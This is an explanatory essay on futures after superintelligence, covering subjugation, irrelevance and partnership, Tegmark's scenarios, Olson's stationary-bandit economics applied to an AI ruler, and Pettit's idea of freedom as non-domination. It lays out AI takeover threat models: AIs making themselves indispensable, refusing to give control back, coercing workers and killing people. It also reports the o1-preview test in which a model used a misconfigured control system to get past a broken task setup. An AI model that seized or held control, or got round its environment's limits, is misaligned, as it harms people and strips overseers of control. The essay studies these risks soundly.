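# Subjugation, irrelevance or partnership: the futures open to humans after superintelligence

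## Subjugation, irrelevance and partnership: what the three words mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Their abilities are still uneven, and the methods for controlling them are imperfect.

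Writers who expect superintelligence disagree about what would become of people afterwards. Some expect subjugation, in which AI rules people against their will. Others expect irrelevance, in which the world no longer has any use for people. Still others hope for partnership, in which humans and AI share power. Some writers accept the danger of partnership with a superintelligence because they think the alternatives are subjugation or irrelevance.

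*Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers five long-term possibilities and argues that four of them collapse or end in human extinction. It compares the fifth, "true partnership", to the relationship between human cells and the mitochondria that produce their energy, neither of which can live without the other. An argument by elimination depends on a complete list of options, so it matters what "subjugation", "irrelevance" and "partnership" each cover.

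### Alignment, extinction and disempowerment

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's threat to human existence, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some entity, whether a person, an institution, or humanity as a whole. By this definition, an AI that faithfully serves one dictator is aligned. The same history calls the alignment problem unsolved.

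Disempowerment is the loss of people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions that govern their lives. It is permanent if they cannot regain that ability. Public debate often lumps it together with extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the two apart, with a third outcome between them:

- Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short of it.
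- Irreversible civilizational collapse leaves people alive but permanently without the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might be numerous, healthy and rich the whole time.

The outcomes can overlap, since extinction also ends human influence. But evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that the survivors could never rebuild or would have no say in what they built.

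The Sienickis write effective human agency as $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 people have no meaningful influence at time $t$, and at 1 they have a great deal. Nobody can currently measure this number, and the Sienickis offer it only as an indication of direction. It also doesn't specify how influence is spread among people, so a world in which a dozen people command everything might score quite well even though everyone else would be powerless.

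A low $H$ does not mean the loss is permanent. The Sienickis use a separate quantity for permanence, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, which is the probability that people keep or recover their influence given that some specified hazardous process is under way. In a country under a temporary emergency government, $H$ is low but $Q$ may be high. $H$ is high today in a society that can still overrule its AI systems, but $Q$ may be low if that society is steadily losing everyone who knows how to run things without them.

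People who let an AI run the power grid keep their authority as long as they can still change its instructions or replace it, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. Disempowerment begins if they lose that ability, which could happen through many individually sensible acts of delegation (gradual disempowerment), without any disaster or fight. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which humanity voluntarily gives up control to its own AIs.

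### Four questions to ask of any future

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The comparison is about who decides, however well the gorillas are treated, so it applies even to a gorilla in a well-run reserve.

People can also feel that they are deciding when they are not. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock (2026) imagines an AI that wants human servants and gets them by convincing people that it is serving them. It has them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths and install monitors everywhere. The joke is that people are already doing all this. The scenario suggests that people's sense of being in charge is weak evidence of who is in charge. It is not evidence that any AI has such a plan, since companies have their own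 reasons to build data centres, and Stock himself does not believe in AI doomsdays.

One question is who has leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it. Citizens have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes and obedience; as Tegmark (2017) points out in *Life 3.0*, a government that gives them too little in return risks overthrow. Stock gives an extreme example of an AI with leverage over humans. It spends a century making itself indispensable, then switches itself off. Power, water and transport stop, and while the AI waits, 95% of the population dies within months, without a shot being fired.

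How well do people live? This covers health, safety and comfort, and also whether people find their lives worth living.

It matters whether people can reverse the arrangement, because a decent government that nobody can remove may be a bigger problem than a bad one that voters can remove. Bostrom worries that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so they would have only one chance to get it right.

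With these questions the three words become more exact, and it turns out that they do not all answer the same question.

Subjugation is disempowerment in which an AI ruler imposes its will on people who would refuse it if they could. The term is mainly about who decides, so subjugated people may live well or badly. Benevolent rule is rule by an AI that treats people well but that they cannot remove or overrule. Whether people should ever choose such rule became actively disputed in late 2026, under the name "handover".

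Irrelevance means that people have lost their leverage. They are economically irrelevant when production no longer requires human work, so they cannot earn a living by it. They are politically irrelevant when their rulers, who could themselves be human, no longer need their work, taxes, military service or consent.

Partnership is a lasting arrangement in which humans and AI both have a share in decisions and neither can dictate to the other. This rules out arrangements in which one side has a say only as long as the other allows it.

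The three futures overlap, and some possible futures fit none of them. Stock's deluded servants are subjugated but still needed. Someone who lives on dividends from robot factories and votes in honest elections is economically irrelevant but not subjugated.

Living standards are also a separate question from the others. In the scenario Tegmark calls the benevolent dictator, an AI has abolished poverty and disease, and people choose among sectors of the Earth devoted to art, learning, religion, parties or wildlife. But they have no political power, and everybody wears a device that can watch, sedate or execute its wearer. Those who would like more say in running their society keep quiet because a challenge would be suicidal. Conversely, a worker who has lost her job to a machine might live on very little but still be able to vote, with others like her, for a government that taxes the machines.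 Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online map of 26 possible futures, plots human control on one axis and wellbeing on the other. Most of its futures involve surrendering control, which reflects what people have imagined so far and doesn't measure how likely those futures are.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark, a physicist, describes twelve situations that could follow the race to build human-level AI. He chose them to cover the range of hopes and fears he had met among researchers, and the list isn't meant to be complete. The answers below follow his descriptions. The last column applies the definitions above, which takes some judgement.

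| Scenario | Who decides? | Who has leverage? | How well do people live? | Can people reverse it? | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | AIs on most matters; people on their own property | AIs; people have only land to sell | Mostly in comfort, but nothing prevents misery | No | Irrelevance, with legal rights |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI | The AI | In luxury, though many find life hollow | No | Benevolent rule |
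| Egalitarian utopia | People | People | Very well, on a guaranteed income | Yes, until someone builds superintelligence | None: no superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | People, except on building superintelligence | The AI, on that one matter | As well as they manage by themselves | Not the ban | AI rule over a single question |
| Protector god | People on most things, within limits a hidden AI sets | The AI | Well, with some preventable suffering | No; they may not know it exists | Hidden benevolent rule |
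| Enslaved god | The humans who control the AI | Those humans, while confinement holds | Anywhere from utopia to brutal repression | The controllers can; others perhaps not | None: humans dominate the AI |
| Conquerors | AI | AI | They are dead | No | Extinction |
| Descendants | AI | AI | Very well, until the last generation dies | No | Extinction |
| Zookeeper | One AI | The AI | Fed and safe, but unhappy with their lot | No | Subjugation |
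| 1984 | A human-made surveillance state | The state; no individual has much | Without the benefits of advanced AI | No | None: human tyranny |
| Reversion | Scattered farming communities | People, over one another | By early medieval means | Not for a millennium or more | None: no superintelligence |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | Nobody | They are dead | No | Extinction, without superintelligence |

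Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios end in human extinction, which none of the three words covers. Two of these, conquerors and descendants, differ less than they seem to. In the descendants scenario, AIs replace humanity gently, giving each person a lovable robot child to be proud of. Tegmark observes that over the billions of years to come, the only difference between the two scenarios is how the last human generations feel about being replaced. Those generations could not be sure that the robots had really adopted their values.

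Three other scenarios avoid superintelligence and leave humans alive, though people lose far more in some than in others. The egalitarian utopia keeps people in charge, but Tegmark doubts it would last, because its technology keeps improving. Reversion begins with an engineered pandemic that cuts the world's population to about 100 million.

### The hard cases

The zookeeper scenario looks like subjugation, since the people in it lament their fate. It also fits irrelevance, because the AI keeps a few humans as curiosities, much as humans keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Tegmark writes that the scenario could arise another way, if designers instruct an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy and it confines them to a kind of happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs. These people might not object. If subjugation is rule that people would refuse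 if they could, the test has to be whether they would refuse it with clear heads and a fair picture of the alternatives, because otherwise an AI could end subjugation by drugging people until they stopped objecting.

The protector god is harder to classify. This AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. People in this world make most of their own decisions, but they cannot contest the interventions because they never learn of them. The AI may also hold back human technology to stay hidden. People's agency in the Sienickis' sense is therefore lower than they would report if asked. Tegmark expects many people to like the arrangement because it resembles what monotheists already believe in or hope for, but anyone who would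 refuse it if they knew about it is being subjugated without their knowledge.

In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, humans dominate the AI instead. They confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, which Tegmark thinks is what some AI researchers aim for by default. The AI is aligned with its controllers, and everyone else depends on what those controllers are like. They could end disease and poverty, or they could run a tyranny that needs its subjects' work no more than an AI ruler would. Ordinary people can therefore become politically irrelevant even though humans still make all the decisions.

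The arrangement isn't partnership either, because the AI has no share in the decisions. It may seriously wrong the AI if the AI is conscious, though Tegmark allows that designers might build one that enjoys serving or feels nothing. He also doubts that the arrangement is stable. The AI may break out, or the controllers' aims may become horrible over a few generations. If rival groups each control such an AI, the group that believes its AI is stronger will be tempted to strike first.

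The libertarian utopia is the only one of the twelve scenarios that sounds like partnership. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, describes humans and superintelligences coexisting peacefully "thanks to property rights", alongside cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds running as software). Tegmark's full description is less reassuring, because competing superintelligences own most of the machine zones, where nearly all computation takes place, and no other entity can challenge their power. The superintelligences have agreed on a single rule, the protection of private property, which extends to humans. Many people sell a little land to the machines in return for an income for themselves and their descendants. Even those who stay in human-only zones are better off than most people today.

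The machines need humans for nothing, so it is unclear why they would keep to the rule. Tegmark cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who speculates that AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that humans owe their existence to their DNA but still thwart its goals with birth control. Even law-abiding machines could persuade humans to sell them the land bit by bit. The humans in this scenario have comfort and legal title but no leverage to defend either, so irrelevance is probably the fairest name for their position, even if the machines treat them well.

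On these definitions, none of Tegmark's twelve scenarios is a clear case of partnership between people and a superintelligence. This does not rule out partnership, because Tegmark never meant the list to be complete. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay that draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, explores arrangements other than subjugation and eradication that powerful agents tend to reach with one another. Its examples, though, concern agents that are *mutually* powerful, whereas in the libertarian utopia only the machines are powerful.

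## Subjugation: rule by AI against people's will

An AI that ruled people against their will would need enough armed force to defeat those who resisted, and enough control over communications to stop them from organizing. It would need electricity, and money or another way to get people to supply what it could not make. Human rulers need most of these things too, but an AI would also have to replace the chips it runs on as they wear out, which takes mines, factories, power stations and people who know how to run them.

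In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, debate when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. He points out that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

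Until then, an AI ruler would depend on people who could stop working. Lee can imagine an intermediate stage in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers is vulnerable to strikes, but Cotra notes that an AI needing only a few thousand might manage with coerced workers or willing defectors.

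### How hostile rule could begin and last

An AI could start to take power before it had any robots. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, compares large numbers of AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. It argues that we should worry about the AIs for the same reason we would worry about those humans.

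People might also give an AI most of what it needed to take control. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes superintelligences building an industrial economy by directing robots, or at first by coaching unskilled workers over the phone. Whoever did this first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so competitors would feel pressure to follow. Stock adds that armed forces are already adapting their weapons for AI control. The AI's only hostile act might then be refusing to give control back.

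In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects the number of deaths to depend partly on how strong the AI is. A weaker AI might have to kill more people to be confident of winning, but it might also spare people to keep human allies for a while.

Once established, an AI ruler might be very hard to remove. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), explains that even brutal human rulers often survive because someone who joins a rebellion bears the full risk but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. When autocrats do fall, the cause is often something other than rebellion, such as a dispute over succession. An AI with backup copies would not die and leave a vacancy, and an army of machines might be less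 likely than human soldiers to change sides. A rival AI could still displace it, but that might only replace one AI ruler with another.

### Life under three kinds of ruler

What people's days were like would depend on what the ruler wanted from them.

Suppose the AI lives off people's work. A woman who repairs cables spends her shift following instructions from an earpiece, and much of what she produces goes to the AI. The streets are safe because the AI loses the output of any worker who is killed. There may also be good clinics and schools, because healthy, educated workers produce more. But the AI gains nothing directly from people who are too old or ill to work, so it has a reason to look after them only if neglecting them would make everyone else less productive.

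A ruler that confines people might only want them to stay out of the way. They would get food and shelter but could not leave, or build anything that might threaten the AI. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep humans alive could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping the survivors in a shelter. People in Tegmark's zoo live a more comfortable version of this life. In either case a strike would achieve nothing, because nobody needs the prisoners' work.

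An AI ruler that ignored people would give no orders and collect no taxes. People could farm, trade and hold elections. But if the AI wanted a valley for a factory or a river for cooling, it would take it, and people would have no one to negotiate with. This is only partly subjugation, because the AI would override people when they were in its way and otherwise leave them alone.

It isn't obvious why a superintelligence would keep people as subjects, since guarding them takes effort and they might build a rival AI. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind. The best-developed answer comes from economics and applies to the ruler that lives off people's work.

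### The stationary bandit

Olson got his theory from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also fought off bandits, including the army of a man known as White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People therefore have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking only part, since his victims will then produce something for him to tax next year. He may even pay for roads and courts if they increase his takings. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest", and compares the stationary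 bandit to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

To see how much such a ruler would take, suppose output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate, so people produce 100 if he takes nothing and stop work if he takes everything. His revenue is the tax rate times output, or 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
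| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of the revenue curve, 100(1 − 2*t*), is zero at *t* = 50%. At that rate the ruler collects 25, the most he can get, and his subjects keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without him if they could have kept the peace themselves.

The ruler's interests also differ from his subjects' on public works. Say a canal costs 10 and would raise output by 15. The society as a whole would gain from it, but the ruler would pay 10 and get back only 7.50 in tax, so he doesn't build it.

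The outcome also depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. Olson notes that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. At the extreme, he becomes a roving bandit again. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that much of Olson's argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and he cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not fit. An AI might pursue its aims more consistently than Stalin did, but those aims might have nothing to do with revenue from humans.

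### Thompson's four stages

The economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in November 2025). He grants much of what pessimists assume. His AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants more resources, and after the opening stage is far stronger than any government. It wants to make paperclips, which require zinc, and humans own the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections from the scenario one at a time.

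At first, governments can punish the AI by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI prefers stealing to trading, but prefers trading to being punished for stealing. People will punish a theft only if punishing it would hurt them less than letting it go. So the AI trades whenever the threat is credible, though it may get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing. This result depends on the power of human governments, which a superintelligence might well escape.

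In the next stage no government can punish the AI, but there are several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory. If the local one takes everything, people move their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period by taking a moderate amount. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a unit of income next period compared with one now. It will hold back if

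δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

An AI has reason to hold back only if taking everything would lose it more in future income than it would gain today. This stage depends on the assumption that people can really leave and that some rival will take less from them. That assumption fails if the AIs collude.

Thompson then considers one dominant AI ruling people who cannot leave. The same inequality applies, but the AI's income after a seizure now falls because people who have lost everything produce little, as with Olson's stationary bandit. With the numbers from the table, people who expect a 50% tax produce 50, so *T* is 25 and *S* is 50. If the AI could get only 5 a year after a total seizure, it would prefer taxing to seizing when δ is at least 25/45, or about 0.56.

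Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that one safety proposal, to build AIs that care only about the short term, might therefore backfire. But even an AI that could last indefinitely has the same reason as Olson's insecure autocrat to grab what it can if it expects a newer model to displace it next year.

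Thompson also thinks the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax rate, so that people invest more. Olson's work gives a reason to doubt this. No court can make an absolute ruler keep his promises, so they are never completely credible.

In the final stage, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Let *E* be the value to the AI of trading with people, *I* the value of ignoring them, and β the weight it gives to goods delivered later. The AI pays if β ≥ *I*/*E*. Otherwise it ignores people and they live at subsistence. Thompson describes people's position as getting worse at every stage, but in this last game's payoffs a patient AI leaves them with their best outcome.

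This stage assumes that *E* is larger than *I*, so that the AI gains more from human zinc than from anything else it could do with the same effort, and that the AI cannot force people to work. Thompson treats forced labour separately, as a version of the monopolist. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased the total it could extract. He infers that self-interest would protect slaves from gratuitous cruelty. This is weak protection, because it would not cover cruelty that made people work harder, which human slave-owners often used.

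### When the ruler no longer needs human output

In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc from human miners. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI could mine zinc faster than people, but it would do better to spend its time on interstellar engineering and leave the mining to them.

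Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the same principle in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, then disputes its relevance. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Specializing and trading cuts the efficient country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the inefficient country's from 50 to 45. But this arithmetic assumes that both workforces continue to exist. It compares trade only with no trade, but the stronger side could also take the weaker side's land and use it for something else. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but for many of them the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The horse population fell by over 80% from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the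 website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In the tax example, human subjects bring the ruler 25 a year. Suppose the ruler could replace them, at a cost of 1,000, with machines that would bring in 30 a year using the same land and energy. The ruler would gain 5 a year, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total, so a very patient ruler, with δ above 0.995, would replace them. Patience gives a ruler reason not to plunder people it can't replace, but once it can replace them, patience makes it more willing to pay to do so.

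If the ruler has no use for human output, tax revenue is worthless to it, so a rate of 50% is no better for it than 0% or 100%. Under the theory, it then has no reason to rob people or to feed them. Thompson's last stage fails in a similar way. As the payoff from ignoring people (*I*) rises towards the payoff from trading with them (*E*), the patience required rises towards 1, and once *I* exceeds *E*, no amount of patience is enough. Olson gives an example of a missing incentive to keep subjects. Hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to take slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own keep to make guarding them worthwhile.

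Thompson writes that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its other activities. He adds that people could perhaps bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

AI looks most likely to rule people in order to extract their labour while it still needs human workers, which is also when those workers can do most to resist. After that, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them, or whether someone else gave it a reason to spare them.

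### Would an indifferent AI spare people?

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth its sunlight merely because it could easily spare the energy. He is replying to some optimists who say the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no need of the Earth. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth would reduce the AI's energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is $77, and he will not send you $77 merely because he can afford to. If humans offered to trade for the sunlight, it would be like trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77 when he can buy one for much less elsewhere.

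Yudkowsky's argument shows that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep humans alive just because doing so would take few resources, and it seems right as a reply to optimists who assume otherwise. But it doesn't show that an AI would have no other reason. Yudkowsky himself notes that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would be enough to run eight billion human bodies if the AI wanted to.

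*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also starts from the premise that keeping humans alive would take few of an AI's resources, but it reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might leave an AI with a slight concern for people. Most humans would not want to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took few resources, and an AI might feel the same about us. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of the way farmers extract value from them, but the essay argues that an AI with no use for people would have no such reason to make them suffer. People might live very well on a tiny share of the resources in the reachable universe, which the essay puts at about 4 billion galaxies. But they could never become the equals of the strongest AIs, because that would take far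 more matter than they had.

One reader of the essay objected that the balance is fragile, since an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. Another pointed out that billionaires sometimes pay for things that benefit the public, as Jeff Bezos did when he recovered Apollo 11 engines from the ocean floor, but the public doesn't get to choose what it receives. A very stingy AI might even preserve only the species, letting everyone now alive die and recreating humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

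Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because someone else, perhaps aliens, would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or be racing other AIs, or never get round to something that mattered so little to it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

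If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He acknowledges that these are guesses about something nobody has observed. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. Both accept that sparing people would take an AI few resources, so they disagree mainly about how likely it is to care.

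The sunlight argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview as evidence that training already produces determined AIs. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that a configuration error had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

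The test shows that a model trained to solve hard problems may get around obstacles in ways its testers did not plan. The model was still pursuing its assigned task, so the test is not evidence of a drive to rule. Such a model might take control of something to help with a task, but this one did not try to keep any control after it finished.

### Do powerful agents usually settle for less than conquest?

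A more general reason for hope, from evolutionary biology and game theory, is that agents with conflicting aims often cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone, since the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans protect bees, mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Superintelligence would make killing easier, but also cooperation and avoidance, so on this argument there is no reason to think that catastrophe would become a more common result.

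The examples depend on conditions that might not hold between people and a superintelligence. The wolves and the bees are safe because they are useful. Humans would have less reason to protect bees if machines could pollinate crops more cheaply. Swimmers lose little by avoiding jellyfish because they don't want anything the jellyfish have, but an AI that wanted the Earth's land or sunlight could not get it by staying away. People were indifferent to many rainforest species but still destroyed them by using their habitat for other purposes. The number of pairs of species that live peacefully is also weak evidence, because most pairs never compete for anything, whereas an AI built on Earth would use the same land and electricity as people.

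The argument is stronger for a period in which people and AIs can still do each other serious damage, since both sides would then have a reason to compromise. But its supposedly peaceful outcomes include some that would leave people unfree, such as domestication, in which an AI looks after people much as people look after cats. Domestication would be far better than extinction, and some people might live more comfortably than they do now, but it would still be subjugation for anyone who would refuse it.

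## Benevolent rule, and handing over control by choice

People might not feel subjugated by an AI that looked after them as well as they look after their cats. Some people even like the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015, "We want to be the family pet".

If subjugation means rule that people would refuse if they could, a benevolent AI could subjugate one woman but not her sister. Suppose both live comfortably under an AI that neither can remove. The first would keep it even if she understood the alternatives and could choose freely. The second wants her country to govern itself again, so by this definition only she is subjugated. But the first sister's comfort lasts only as long as the AI chooses to provide it, and changing her mind about its rule would make no difference.

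joec (2026), in *I Did This Without Your Knowledge*, a short story on LessWrong, imagines how such rule might begin. A teenager called Seth wakes to find a message on his phone from an AI that controls every device connected to the internet and has made itself responsible for the planet. It assures him that his family is safe. It can knock anyone unconscious, or do worse, and it admits that telling him so is a threat. For some months it will need human workers, whom it will pay well, and it won't punish anyone who declines. Seth has to stay near his phone or indoors near wifi, and if he starts to wander off without the phone he will feel a tingling, then something stronger.

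The AI is polite, apparently honest and generous with wages. Whether Seth is still free depends on what freedom is.

### Freedom as non-domination

According to the doctrine of negative liberty, people are free to do something if nobody stops them. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks freedom requires more than this. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still a slave, even though nobody is stopping him from doing anything. Pettit's own example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but still holds the reins.

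Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even power that its holder uses kindly. One party dominates another to the extent that it has

1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if those with power can interfere or not as they please, without having to take account of the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. The definition depends on what the powerful can do, so a kind master dominates his slave even if he never interferes.

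Pettit's view also allows interference without domination. A government that taxes its citizens interferes with them. But if they can challenge the tax in public and in court, and can remove the government, then on his view it doesn't dominate them, even though they might prefer not to pay.

Seth's AI meets all three conditions. It can knock him out, he has no court to appeal to, and the choices at stake include where he goes for a walk. The wages and the honesty don't change this. The AI's need for human workers does help Seth a little, but it lasts only a few months. If enough people refused to work during that time, they might get something in return, but afterward they would have no leverage.

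Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit distinguishes how intense it is from how many choices it covers. An AI that could override people only to stop them from making nuclear weapons would dominate them less than one that could override any of their choices.

Pettit also offers a rough test for domination, the eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are rich and others poor. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. But the test measures what people feel, so people who don't understand their own situation can pass it while being dominated, as those living under Tegmark's hidden protector god would.

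### Sparrow's argument, step by step

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, uses Pettit's account to argue that making a superintelligence friendly would not make it safe for human freedom. Luck, who disagrees with him, sets out the argument in numbered steps, roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
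4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would dispute the first step, and Pettit also thinks that justice and democracy depend on freedom. The second step follows from his definition of freedom, if wanting freedom means wanting all of it. Most of Sparrow's paper defends the third step.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even one that interfered only for their good. A dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator, because their freedom disappears as soon as he decides that it should. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

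Perhaps the AI could ask people what they want before it acts. Humans would be the legislature, and the AI would be the executive that works out how to achieve what they have decided. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, and that people can often use AI as a tool in this way. But to be free, people also need some way to stop a government that they fail to convince, and the ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, the AI would listen to people only as long as it chose to.

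The most difficult case for Sparrow is an AI designed so that it can never want to harm people. He accepts that human freedom would survive if the AI really *could not* act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something so limited would count as an agent. Luck thinks this last doubt has merit but should not be taken too far, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Sparrow's more practical worry is that an AI with permanently fixed motives might get people's interests slightly wrong and never correct the mistake.

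Much depends here on the meaning of "arbitrary". In Pettit's earlier work, power is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to track people's interests as those people judge them. An AI with the right fixed motives might pass that test. In his later work, which Luck relies on, interference is arbitrary if the person affected does not control it. By that standard, even an AI that could never harm anyone would dominate people unless they could direct or stop it. The later version seems closer to what bothers people about benevolent rule. If engineers in one company fixed an AI's motives before it took charge, doing that work well would not give a farmer in Kenya any say over those motives.

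Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research may lead to superintelligence has strong reason to reconsider the research itself. But he also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. His argument therefore gives a reason against superintelligence that other reasons might outweigh. If the only alternative were extinction, for instance, someone could accept his whole argument about domination and still choose to live under a benevolent AI.

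### If people live well, does it matter who rules?

Welfarists think that only how well people's lives go ultimately matters, so they would say that domination is bad only when it makes lives worse. A kind master can still make lives worse, because he may turn cruel and because living at his mercy is stressful. But if an AI will never turn cruel, and people know this and aren't afraid, welfarists have no objection to its rule.

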